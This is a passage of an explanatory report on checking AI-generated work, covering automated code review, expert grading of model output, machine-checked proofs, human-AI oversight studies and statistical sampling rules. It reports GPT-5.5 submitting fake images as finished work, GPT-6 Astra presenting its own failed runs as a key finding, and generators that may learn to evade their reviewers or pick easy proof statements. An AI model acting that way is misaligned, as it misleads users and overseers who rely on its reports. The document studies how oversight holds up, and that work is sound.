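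Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on people's. The seven-point gap might mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at reviewing its own model's work. It might also mean that people who delegate a whole change read the comments less carefully, or that they give Codex different kinds of work. An ignored comment can also be right. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled thinking a comment was wrong and said it took an hour of close work to see that it was correct.

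These rates leave out the bugs the reviewer missed. To estimate those, OpenAI took an earlier review model's comments that people had confirmed as correct, and measured how many of the same bugs the current reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Its recall, the share of known bugs it found, was higher on human-written code and fell faster on Codex's code as computation was reduced. Perhaps a model has more trouble finding its own mistakes, or perhaps the bugs that remain in Codex's code are harder to find. In either case, a team that gives its reviewer less computation will lose more recall on code its model wrote than on code people wrote.

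The test can seriously overstate recall because it leaves out any bug that both generations of reviewer miss. Suppose the reviewer finds 80 of 100 known bugs, and the same code contains another 100 that nobody has noticed. If the reviewer misses all of those too, its measured recall is 80% but its true recall is 40%.

Later failures are better evidence because they can expose bugs that every reviewer missed. At OpenAI, fewer accepted changes have later needed a bug fix. That is encouraging, but the generator was improving over the same period. OpenAI does not report a trial that left a random share of changes unreviewed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

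### One reviewer for training and another for programmers

OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the one it trains the generator against, partly because of over-optimisation. The two also work with different information. The training reviewer can use extra details of the task and enforce the instructions exactly. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what a programmer wanted from an incomplete description, and it may report a deliberate choice as an error.

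The costs differ too. Under the rule that Trębacz and colleagues set for deployed comments, this quantity must be positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 15 through lost trust and needless changes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. Pointing out a spelling mistake that would waste two minutes isn't worthwhile even when the reviewer is certain. In training, nobody has to read the comments, but a false alarm wastes an example. If that is equivalent to losing three minutes, the check should object whenever the chance of a real bug is above about 5%.

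With these figures, the deployed reviewer would not report a bug it rated 30% likely. A review without comments therefore means only that the reviewer found no bug it rated likely enough to report. Trębacz and colleagues accept this loss of recall but warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz said in the talk that people had already begun to do so.

OpenAI has kept the review step even as its generators have improved. Its user documentation from the GPT-6.2 period, *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, describes a code review and a separate security review of proposed changes. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said in a podcast interview that every change inside the company must go through a security scan, and that the system blocks any change the scan flags. The interview was reported by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. But OpenAI also offers code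 review to customers, so it does not keep using review purely because it judges review technically necessary.

Another company's figures suggest that programmers are accepting more automated comments over time. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of 180,739 suggestions from the reviewer it sells became code, and that the monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% in eight months. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the comments improved or programmers now let coding agents apply them with less thought.

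### Whole tasks, graded by experts

A programmer's response to a comment is weak evidence of whether the whole job was done well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models whole tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

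*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer round of hand grading. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models graded met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Some of the faults would be easy to miss in a finished report. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The written conclusion could seem reasonable, so a reviewer would have to look at the settings or the failed runs to find the mistake.

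Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model may favour text that resembles its own, or it may apply the same poor standards when judging a draft as when writing it. Either tendency is a problem when a model has to choose between its own draft and someone else's correction.

Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Basic charts are a favourable case for automation because an editor can see many of the likely faults at a glance.

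Even the best AI system fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real paid freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the best system, which used Claude Fable 5, produced acceptable work on 16.1% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best system eight months earlier.

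That system already included a separate critic agent to review the work. Acting as a demanding client, the critic opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with making extra spending improve the work. Even so, human graders rejected more than four-fifths of the projects they assessed. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend per project, compared with $50 for the other models, so the results do not isolate the critic's contribution.

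The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with automated ones. It adjusted the automated graders to match people's judgments of older models, then used them on newer ones. The automated graders ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of the finished object, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model. An automated reviewer that was accurate on older models may therefore need to be compared with human judgment again before anyone trusts it on newer ones.

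### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, some developers have kept an exact checker even for their strongest models. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a result on the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. Andreas Maier writes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that the result has a proof in Lean, an exact checker like Coq. Six days later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the papers' proofs are also machine-checked in Lean.

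Lean checks a proof without relying on the model's opinion of it. Long, unfamiliar arguments are checked the same way as short ones, and a persuasive style does not affect the result. Mathematicians can concentrate on what the theorem says instead of searching thousands of lines for a false step.

People still have to read the formal statement being proved, because someone has to translate the intended claim into Lean's language, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so 2 − 5 comes out as 0. Suppose a developer wants a proof that a shop's discount code never produces a negative total, and the formal statement uses natural numbers for prices. Lean will accept a very short proof, because no natural number is negative. But the shop's real program uses ordinary integers, so it could still compute a total of −$3 when a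 customer uses a $5 voucher on a $2 item.

Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a theorem assumes two things that cannot both be true, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. A reader therefore must check the definitions and assumptions as well as the conclusion. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but a mistake in them can make the proof useless for its purpose.

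A second model can compare the formal statement with the original claim, but that comparison is an ordinary review and can consistently miss some kinds of error. If the same model is trained to write both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded only when Lean accepts the proof, it can earn the reward by choosing statements that are too easy. Settling the statement before the model starts looking for a proof prevents this.

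Knowing that a theorem is correct also does not settle what it means in practice. OpenAI's Fourier result concerns the number of operations in a standard mathematical model of computation, so it does not establish that any program will run faster on a real chip. Anthropic's main cryptographic result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers had to work out whether it threatened systems in use, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that it does not break the US lattice-based standards.

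### The case against reading every line

Some programmers think people should stop reading AI-written code, just as they stopped typing code themselves. In *Human PR Review Is Next* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program), Martin (2026) adopted the rule "I will not read a line of this code" for his own work. He does not consider this safe, but he accepts the risk in exchange for writing code so quickly.

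He has a low opinion of the old reviews. He recalls that some were excellent, but most of the time they dealt with style and other programmers' egos, and no number of them ever guaranteed a release without bugs. Now that a model can repeat a review cheaply and without fatigue, he would run more reviews instead of rationing a person's attention. He also thinks bugs matter less than they did, because the system that wrote them can fix them without taking up a programmer's time.

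Martin replaces line-by-line reading with several checks. Automatic rules block common faults in AI-written code, such as duplication and meaningless tests. Several models then review the change. One gets only the altered lines, another the whole codebase and another only the specification. The system repairs the faults they find and repeats the review. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a customer would. For a service that reports football scores, he would check whether the scores match the games, whether passwords leak and whether answers arrive within a fifth of a second.

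This is a case for moving human review to the program's requirements and behaviour. Sottiaux takes a similar view. He calls AI review superhuman on both correctness and security, and thinks people should spend their time discussing what a change is for, ideally before anyone writes it. That claim is an opinion about his own company's product, but the case for dividing the work this way does not depend on it, because even a perfect bug-finder cannot decide whether the shop should offer discounts.

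Testers who try out a program will miss faults they do not think to trigger. The discount code works when entered once, so a tester who never reloads the page will approve it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and others had that evidence but misread it. Reading the code might have helped with some of these defects, but the participants' trouble interpreting evidence suggests that they could have missed defects that way too.

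Martin admits other losses. Reviews taught programmers how the codebase worked and what their colleagues were doing, and teams will have to find another way to learn this. He also expects somewhat more downtime. He built a tool for the automatic rules and recommends it in the essay, so he has an interest in the method's success.

Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, argues instead that programmers should submit evidence that a change works, including tests and manual checks, and reviewers should concentrate on risk, intent and who is accountable. Osmani sees more room for automation when someone works alone. In a team, review also gives people a shared understanding of the code, which Martin's extra models do not replace.

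CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, releases most of its own low-risk changes without a human reading them. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, would send changes to payments, access rules and databases to an engineer responsible for that area. The company also tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers release risky changes without asking for review, it sends their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. The shop's discount code affects payments, so under Gill's policy an engineer would read the change even though it is only forty lines long.

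### What programmers say they do

A survey from LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, suggests that AI review has not replaced human review at most organisations (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, but 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before accepting it.

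Manual review is not always careful, though. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Most (68%) said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention. An organisation that drops this kind of review may therefore lose less than the phrase "human review" suggests.

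Most respondents would have trouble finding out whether removing human review let more bugs through, because only 22% said their organisation tracked defects that reached users. 24% said it tracked no measure of code review at all. According to 74% of respondents, people usually verify what an AI reviewer flags, but that does not reveal the errors the reviewer accepted. A company that tracks only flags and comments could release more bugs after removing human review and see no change in its figures.

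CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and several other measurements of AI coding also come from firms that sell products. *Agentic Code Review*, by Osmani, draws partly on data from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, they completed more work, but code churn, a measure of how much code gets rewritten, rose by 861%. Osmani is reassured that organisations with competing interests report the same trend, but competitors that all sell ways to measure or review code share an interest in showing that AI-written code needs attention.

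The teams in the Faros data also chose how much AI to use. Those that used more may have taken on newer projects, where programmers rewrite more code anyway. A company would have to assign similar work to teams at random to separate the effect of AI from the choice of project. It would also have to vary the review at random to measure the value of review.

### When AI helps a person check AI

Many teams keep a human reviewer and give that person advice from a model, which can make the person a weaker check on the model's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from institutions including Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute.

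For each question, the researchers combined three people's answers by vote. Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short explanation, in random order and without the model's confidence. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those where its confidence was high. The table applies the published rates to 1,000 questions and separates the questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone.

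| Help given | People right where the model was wrong | People right where the model was right | People right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 127 of 347 | 498 of 653 | 625 |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 71 of 347 | 546 of 653 | 617 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 132 of 366 | 493 of 634 | 625 |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 80 of 366 | 565 of 634 | 645 |

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, yet people still corrected far fewer of its errors. A team that measured only overall accuracy would consider Gemini's help a success and miss that it had made reviewers worse at correcting the model's errors.

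People often failed to choose a correct answer shown on the screen. In a set of questions about lying models, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In those cases, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer the model preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answers had more convincing explanations.

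The comparison by Shi and colleagues has weaknesses. They collected data on each arrangement in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random. The participants were paid online workers, not specialists checking work in their own field, and the researchers chose questions that models found difficult. On two sets of factual questions, the model answering alone could search the web while the one giving advice could not, so the advice did not always match the answer the model gave alone. But two kinds of help had similar effects on the model's errors, which makes it less likely that chance differences between the recruited groups explain the results.

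Unaided people's errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other. On the held-out test questions, someone who always knew which of two sources to believe would have been right about 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between a person and a model, and 75% of the time when choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. This is a reason to keep some human judgments separate, even in a system like Martin's that already uses several models.

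Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, and found no dependable way to tell which of two sources to believe. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, choosing between the sources scored 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better one. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 73% of the time, which is useful but leaves many confident errors.

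Experts may notice a model's mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the deliberately planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, slightly more than the 17% for correct ratings. A team that records only the final rating would miss many of the objections.

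AI help does not always have this effect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial on court cases where a creditor wins because the person sued has not responded. Reviewers checked whether the creditor's papers met a list of requirements. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they worked 24% to 34% faster across the requirements.

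The task probably helps explain the difference. A reviewer can compare a cited address with the one on the claim, but has much less to check in an explanation of why a model seems honest. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw its evidence without its verdict. They also suggest asking people for a judgment before showing them any advice. They want future tests of such methods to include confident but wrong answers, because people would never see these in a system that sends them only low-confidence answers.

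## Deciding when a check can stop: costs, sample sizes and spot checks

Factories have long had to decide whether to inspect parts that are nearly always good. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this in *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it. The same reasoning applies to a review pass, once the rule accounts for the reviewer's mistakes.

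### Deming's all-or-none rule

Suppose a share p of the parts a factory receives is defective. Inspecting a part costs k₁, and repairing a finished product that contains a defective part costs k₂, so inspecting nothing costs p × k₂ per part on average. The factory has to replace a defective part in either case, so the price of the replacement doesn't affect the decision. It should inspect every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and otherwise none. Inspecting half the parts would cost the average of inspecting all and inspecting none, so it can't be cheaper than both.

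In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a bad circuit would have cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have paid only if more than one circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000. Each television had 60 circuits, so the company wasted nearly $18 per television. At a department store, by contrast, only one transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, but checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking paid at any error rate above one in 2,000, so the store needed to check every transaction.

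The rule assumes that inspection finds every defect and a final test catches any faulty product before it leaves the factory. Under these assumptions, a missed defect costs only a repair. A shop that installs a faulty discount code may have no later test, and its loss includes whatever customers gain from the error before someone notices.

### Allowing for an imperfect reviewer

A reviewer of AI work misses some errors and objects to some good work. Let d be its detection rate, f its false-alarm rate, c the cost of a check, L the loss from a missed error and A the cost of a false alarm. The check is worth running if

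p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check. Trębacz and colleagues compare similar quantities in their rule for individual comments, but they use it to decide whether to report a suspected bug, not whether to run the reviewer.

Suppose the reviewer detects 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good changes. A check costs $1, a missed error $200 and a false alarm $10. The table shows what happens if either the generator improves or the reviewer gets worse.

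| | Error rate | Detection rate | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Flags per 1,000 changes | Errors accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 60% | $4.80 | $1.48 | 72 | 16 |
| Better generator | 0.5% | 60% | $0.60 | $1.50 | 53 | 2 |
| Weaker reviewer | 4% | 20% | $1.60 | $1.48 | 56 | 32 |

With the better generator, the check costs more than it saves, so the team should stop running it. With the weaker reviewer, the check saves barely more than it costs, so stopping it would save almost nothing. The generator still makes as many errors as it did at the start, so the team would do better to find another reviewer.

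The number of flags hardly distinguishes the two cases. The number of correct flags doesn't distinguish them either, because it depends on the product p × d. With the better generator, the reviewer correctly flags three errors per 1,000 changes and misses two. A reviewer that detected only 7.5% of the old generator's errors would also correctly flag three, but it would miss 37. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the accepted changes more reliably than the reviewer did.

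*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* separates "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies. Even a frozen reviewer model, which may look predictable, will catch a smaller share of errors if training leaves the generator making mostly errors that the reviewer tends to miss. Trębacz and colleagues have no clean way to measure whether their generator has learned to get around its own checks, so they rely on indirect signs, such as how programmers respond to the reviewer's comments.

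The answer also depends heavily on costs, which a team usually has to guess. With the figures above, the check pays for itself at any error rate over about 1.2%, compared with 0.5% for a perfect reviewer at the same price. If the generator repairs only half of the errors the reviewer finds, and the team uses the unrepaired outputs anyway, the value of a check falls by half. At $20 per review, roughly what Anthropic's service costs, and a 4% error rate, a missed error would have to cost more than about $850 for the check to pay for itself. An error in a payment system could plausibly cost that much, but an error in a page of product descriptions is less likely to.

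### How many clean checks a low error rate requires

Before a team drops a review because errors have become rare, it has to show that they are rare. Surgeons face a similar problem with an operation that has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n.

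If a generator makes errors independently at a rate p, the chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, a team needs about 600 checked answers with no errors. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If an expert spends ten minutes on each answer, the checking takes about 100 hours in the first case and 500 in the second.

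A generator can fail this test even if it is good enough. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600 answers. The team can allow for this by planning a larger test. If the test allows one error, showing a rate below 0.5% takes about 950 checks, and if it allows two, about 1,260. But the team has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it keeps testing batches of 600 until one has no errors, a poor generator will eventually pass.

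The checks also have to detect errors reliably. If the reviewer detects only 60% of errors, 600 clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.83% instead of 0.5%. If it detects only 20%, the limit is 2.5%. No number of clean checks can put an upper limit on the rate of errors that the reviewer never detects.

### Why unreliable labels cannot certify a rare error

Automated judges can label thousands of answers cheaply, but a larger sample does not by itself correct their mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses two sets of answers. Experts and the judge both label a small set to measure how often the judge is wrong, and the judge alone labels a much larger one.

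Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a different group from Aletheia's developers, use such data to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The share of answers that the judge flags depends on the true error rate:

flagged share = f + (d − f) × p

The reviewer in the cost example flags 5% of answers from a generator that never makes an error and 5.275% from one with a 0.5% error rate. Almost all the flags are false alarms in both cases. To tell the two generators apart, the team would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. By Feng and colleagues' formula, experts would have to label about 17,000 correct answers to give even a flawless generator a 50% chance of passing. Those experts could instead certify it directly, without a judge, using 600 checks.

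The method works better when failures are common, and Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. In their simulations with a failure limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from a judge, a good judge made the test better at recognising acceptable models than the human labels alone. When human labels are scarce, the test becomes stricter to allow for the uncertainty, which guards against passing a bad model but fails more good ones.

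Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when it is better to spend a fixed number of human labels on measuring the judge's mistakes than on grading the model directly. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the model's error rate is low, measuring the judge's mistakes is better roughly when the judge makes mistakes less often than the model. For example, a judge that is 99% accurate gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone once the model's error rate is below about 1%.

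Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. So a judge can help compare ordinary models even if it is useless for certifying a very good one.

The correction allows the share of wrong answers to differ between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both. Training against the judge can break that condition. If experts measured the judge's detection rate on the old generator's errors, and the new generator makes mostly errors that the judge misses, the corrected figure will still be too optimistic. The team needs new expert labels on the new generator's work.

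Experts' labels have the same weakness when the experts are often wrong. If experts agree barely more often than chance, as safety researchers initially did on research proposals, their individual verdicts can't show that an error rate is anywhere near as low as 0.5%.

### Spot checks as a middle course

Under Deming's rule, checking a fraction of the work is never the cheapest option, but the rule assumes that the team knows the error rate and that the rate stays constant. A team that stops checking can no longer tell whether that was the right decision. SPC for Excel therefore warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

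Spot checks can be an inexpensive way to guard against a rise in the error rate. In the cost example, a full check of the better generator's work loses about $0.90 per change, so checking one change in ten loses $0.09 per change on average. If the error rate went back to 4% without anyone noticing, the team would miss out on $3.32 in savings for each unchecked change.

The statistician Harold Dodge devised a plan that adjusts the amount of checking automatically. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains that the inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction of the items, and returns to checking every item after a single defect. According to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990), Dodge extended the idea to whole batches, or lots, in 1955. If earlier lots have passed, the inspector skips some of the later ones.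 For AI work, a lot might be all the changes an agent makes in a day.

Suppose a team requires 240 good changes in a row and then checks a random one in ten. If its reviewer finds every error and raises no false alarms, the plan will check about 27% of changes in the long run at an error rate of 0.5%, and practically all of them at 4%. But the plan responds only to the errors the reviewer finds, so a weak reviewer makes the work look better than it is and reduces checking. If the reviewer detects 20% of errors, the plan will check only about 43% of changes at an error rate of 4%.

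A clean run of 240 changes in a single planned test would put the error rate below about 1.25%. Under Dodge's plan, however, the inspector keeps going until a clean run turns up, and a generator with an error rate of 1.25% would get one after about 1,560 changes on average. Reaching the spot-check stage therefore does not prove that the error rate is low, although the plan does limit how much bad work gets through over time.

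Spot checks are also a slow way to detect a sudden rise in errors. If the error rate jumps to 4% while the team is checking one change in ten, a perfect reviewer will find the first error after an average of 250 changes. By then, about nine other errors will have got through. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors will take an average of about 417 changes.

*Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) simulated Dodge's skip-lot plan for an ammunition factory that tests a sample of rounds from every lot. In the version shown here, the factory tests every lot until six in a row pass, then gives each lot a 10% chance of being tested until one fails.

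| Quality of production | Testing saved | Bad lots accepted when testing every lot | Bad lots accepted with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and acceptable | 87% | No bad lots | No bad lots |
| Gradual drift, with some random variation | 37% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Erratic, with no trend | 70% | 30.3% | 79.6% |

The plan worked when recent lots predicted the next one well. When quality varied erratically, it saved a lot of testing but let most of the bad lots through. Boarnet and Powell also tried a method that gives old results less weight with every new lot. As the factory skips lots, its estimate of quality becomes less certain and it becomes more likely to test the next lot. With a strict risk limit, this method saved 23% of the testing when quality drifted gradually and accepted 16.7% of bad lots, barely more than full testing did. When quality varied erratically, the same method accepted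 71% of bad lots.

### When to go back to full checks

Dodge's plan restores full inspection after a single confirmed error. That is a sensible default for AI work too, but some reasons to restore full checks will not show up in the spot checks.

The international standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026) covers a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and inspectors must apply it separately to each process. By that logic, a new model version starts with no record, even if it has the same name and scores better on benchmarks. A higher average score is a poor reason to carry the old record over, because a model can improve overall and still get worse at some tasks, as in *Phantom Gains*. A major change to the model's instructions or tools also changes the process.

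The January 2026 edition added rules for switching between ordinary and skip-lot inspection, and guidance on which producers and products qualify. If quality gets worse, ISO recommends stricter inspection or ending acceptance by sampling. An AI team can write down similar conditions before it reduces its checks, while nobody has a deadline that depends on skipping them.

New tasks cause the same problem as a new model. Six hundred clean edits to product descriptions are no evidence that changes to the checkout page will be clean. The record applies only to the kind of work it came from, so a team should return to full checks when the generator starts on a new part of the program or a new type of request.

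Rare but severe errors are a reason not to start skipping checks. Suppose one change in 10,000 opens a security hole that costs $100,000. The average loss is $10 per change, so a reviewer that finds 60% of such holes saves an average of $6 per change and costs $1.50. If the team checked only one change in ten, it would miss at least nine-tenths of the holes. Even a perfect reviewer would then find a hole only about once in 100,000 changes, so the spot checks would look clean for a long time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean checks. Boarnet and Powell advise against skipping wherever any increase in accepted bad lots could seriously harm the people who use the product.

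Errors that cluster also undermine these calculations. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman call a process "in statistical control" if each item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. They worked out limits, which don't rely on that assumption, on the share of defects that gets through Dodge-type plans. AI work can easily violate the assumption, since an agent that misunderstands how the shop rounds its prices may repeat the mistake in every change it makes that day.

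Suppose 600 checked changes come from 30 sessions with 20 changes each, and the changes in a session are either all right or all wrong. The team then has 30 independent results, not 600, and a clean record puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10% instead of 0.5%. It would learn more by checking one change from each of 600 sessions. When a spot check finds an error, the team should also check the other changes from the same session, including those it has already accepted, because returning to full checks protects only later work.
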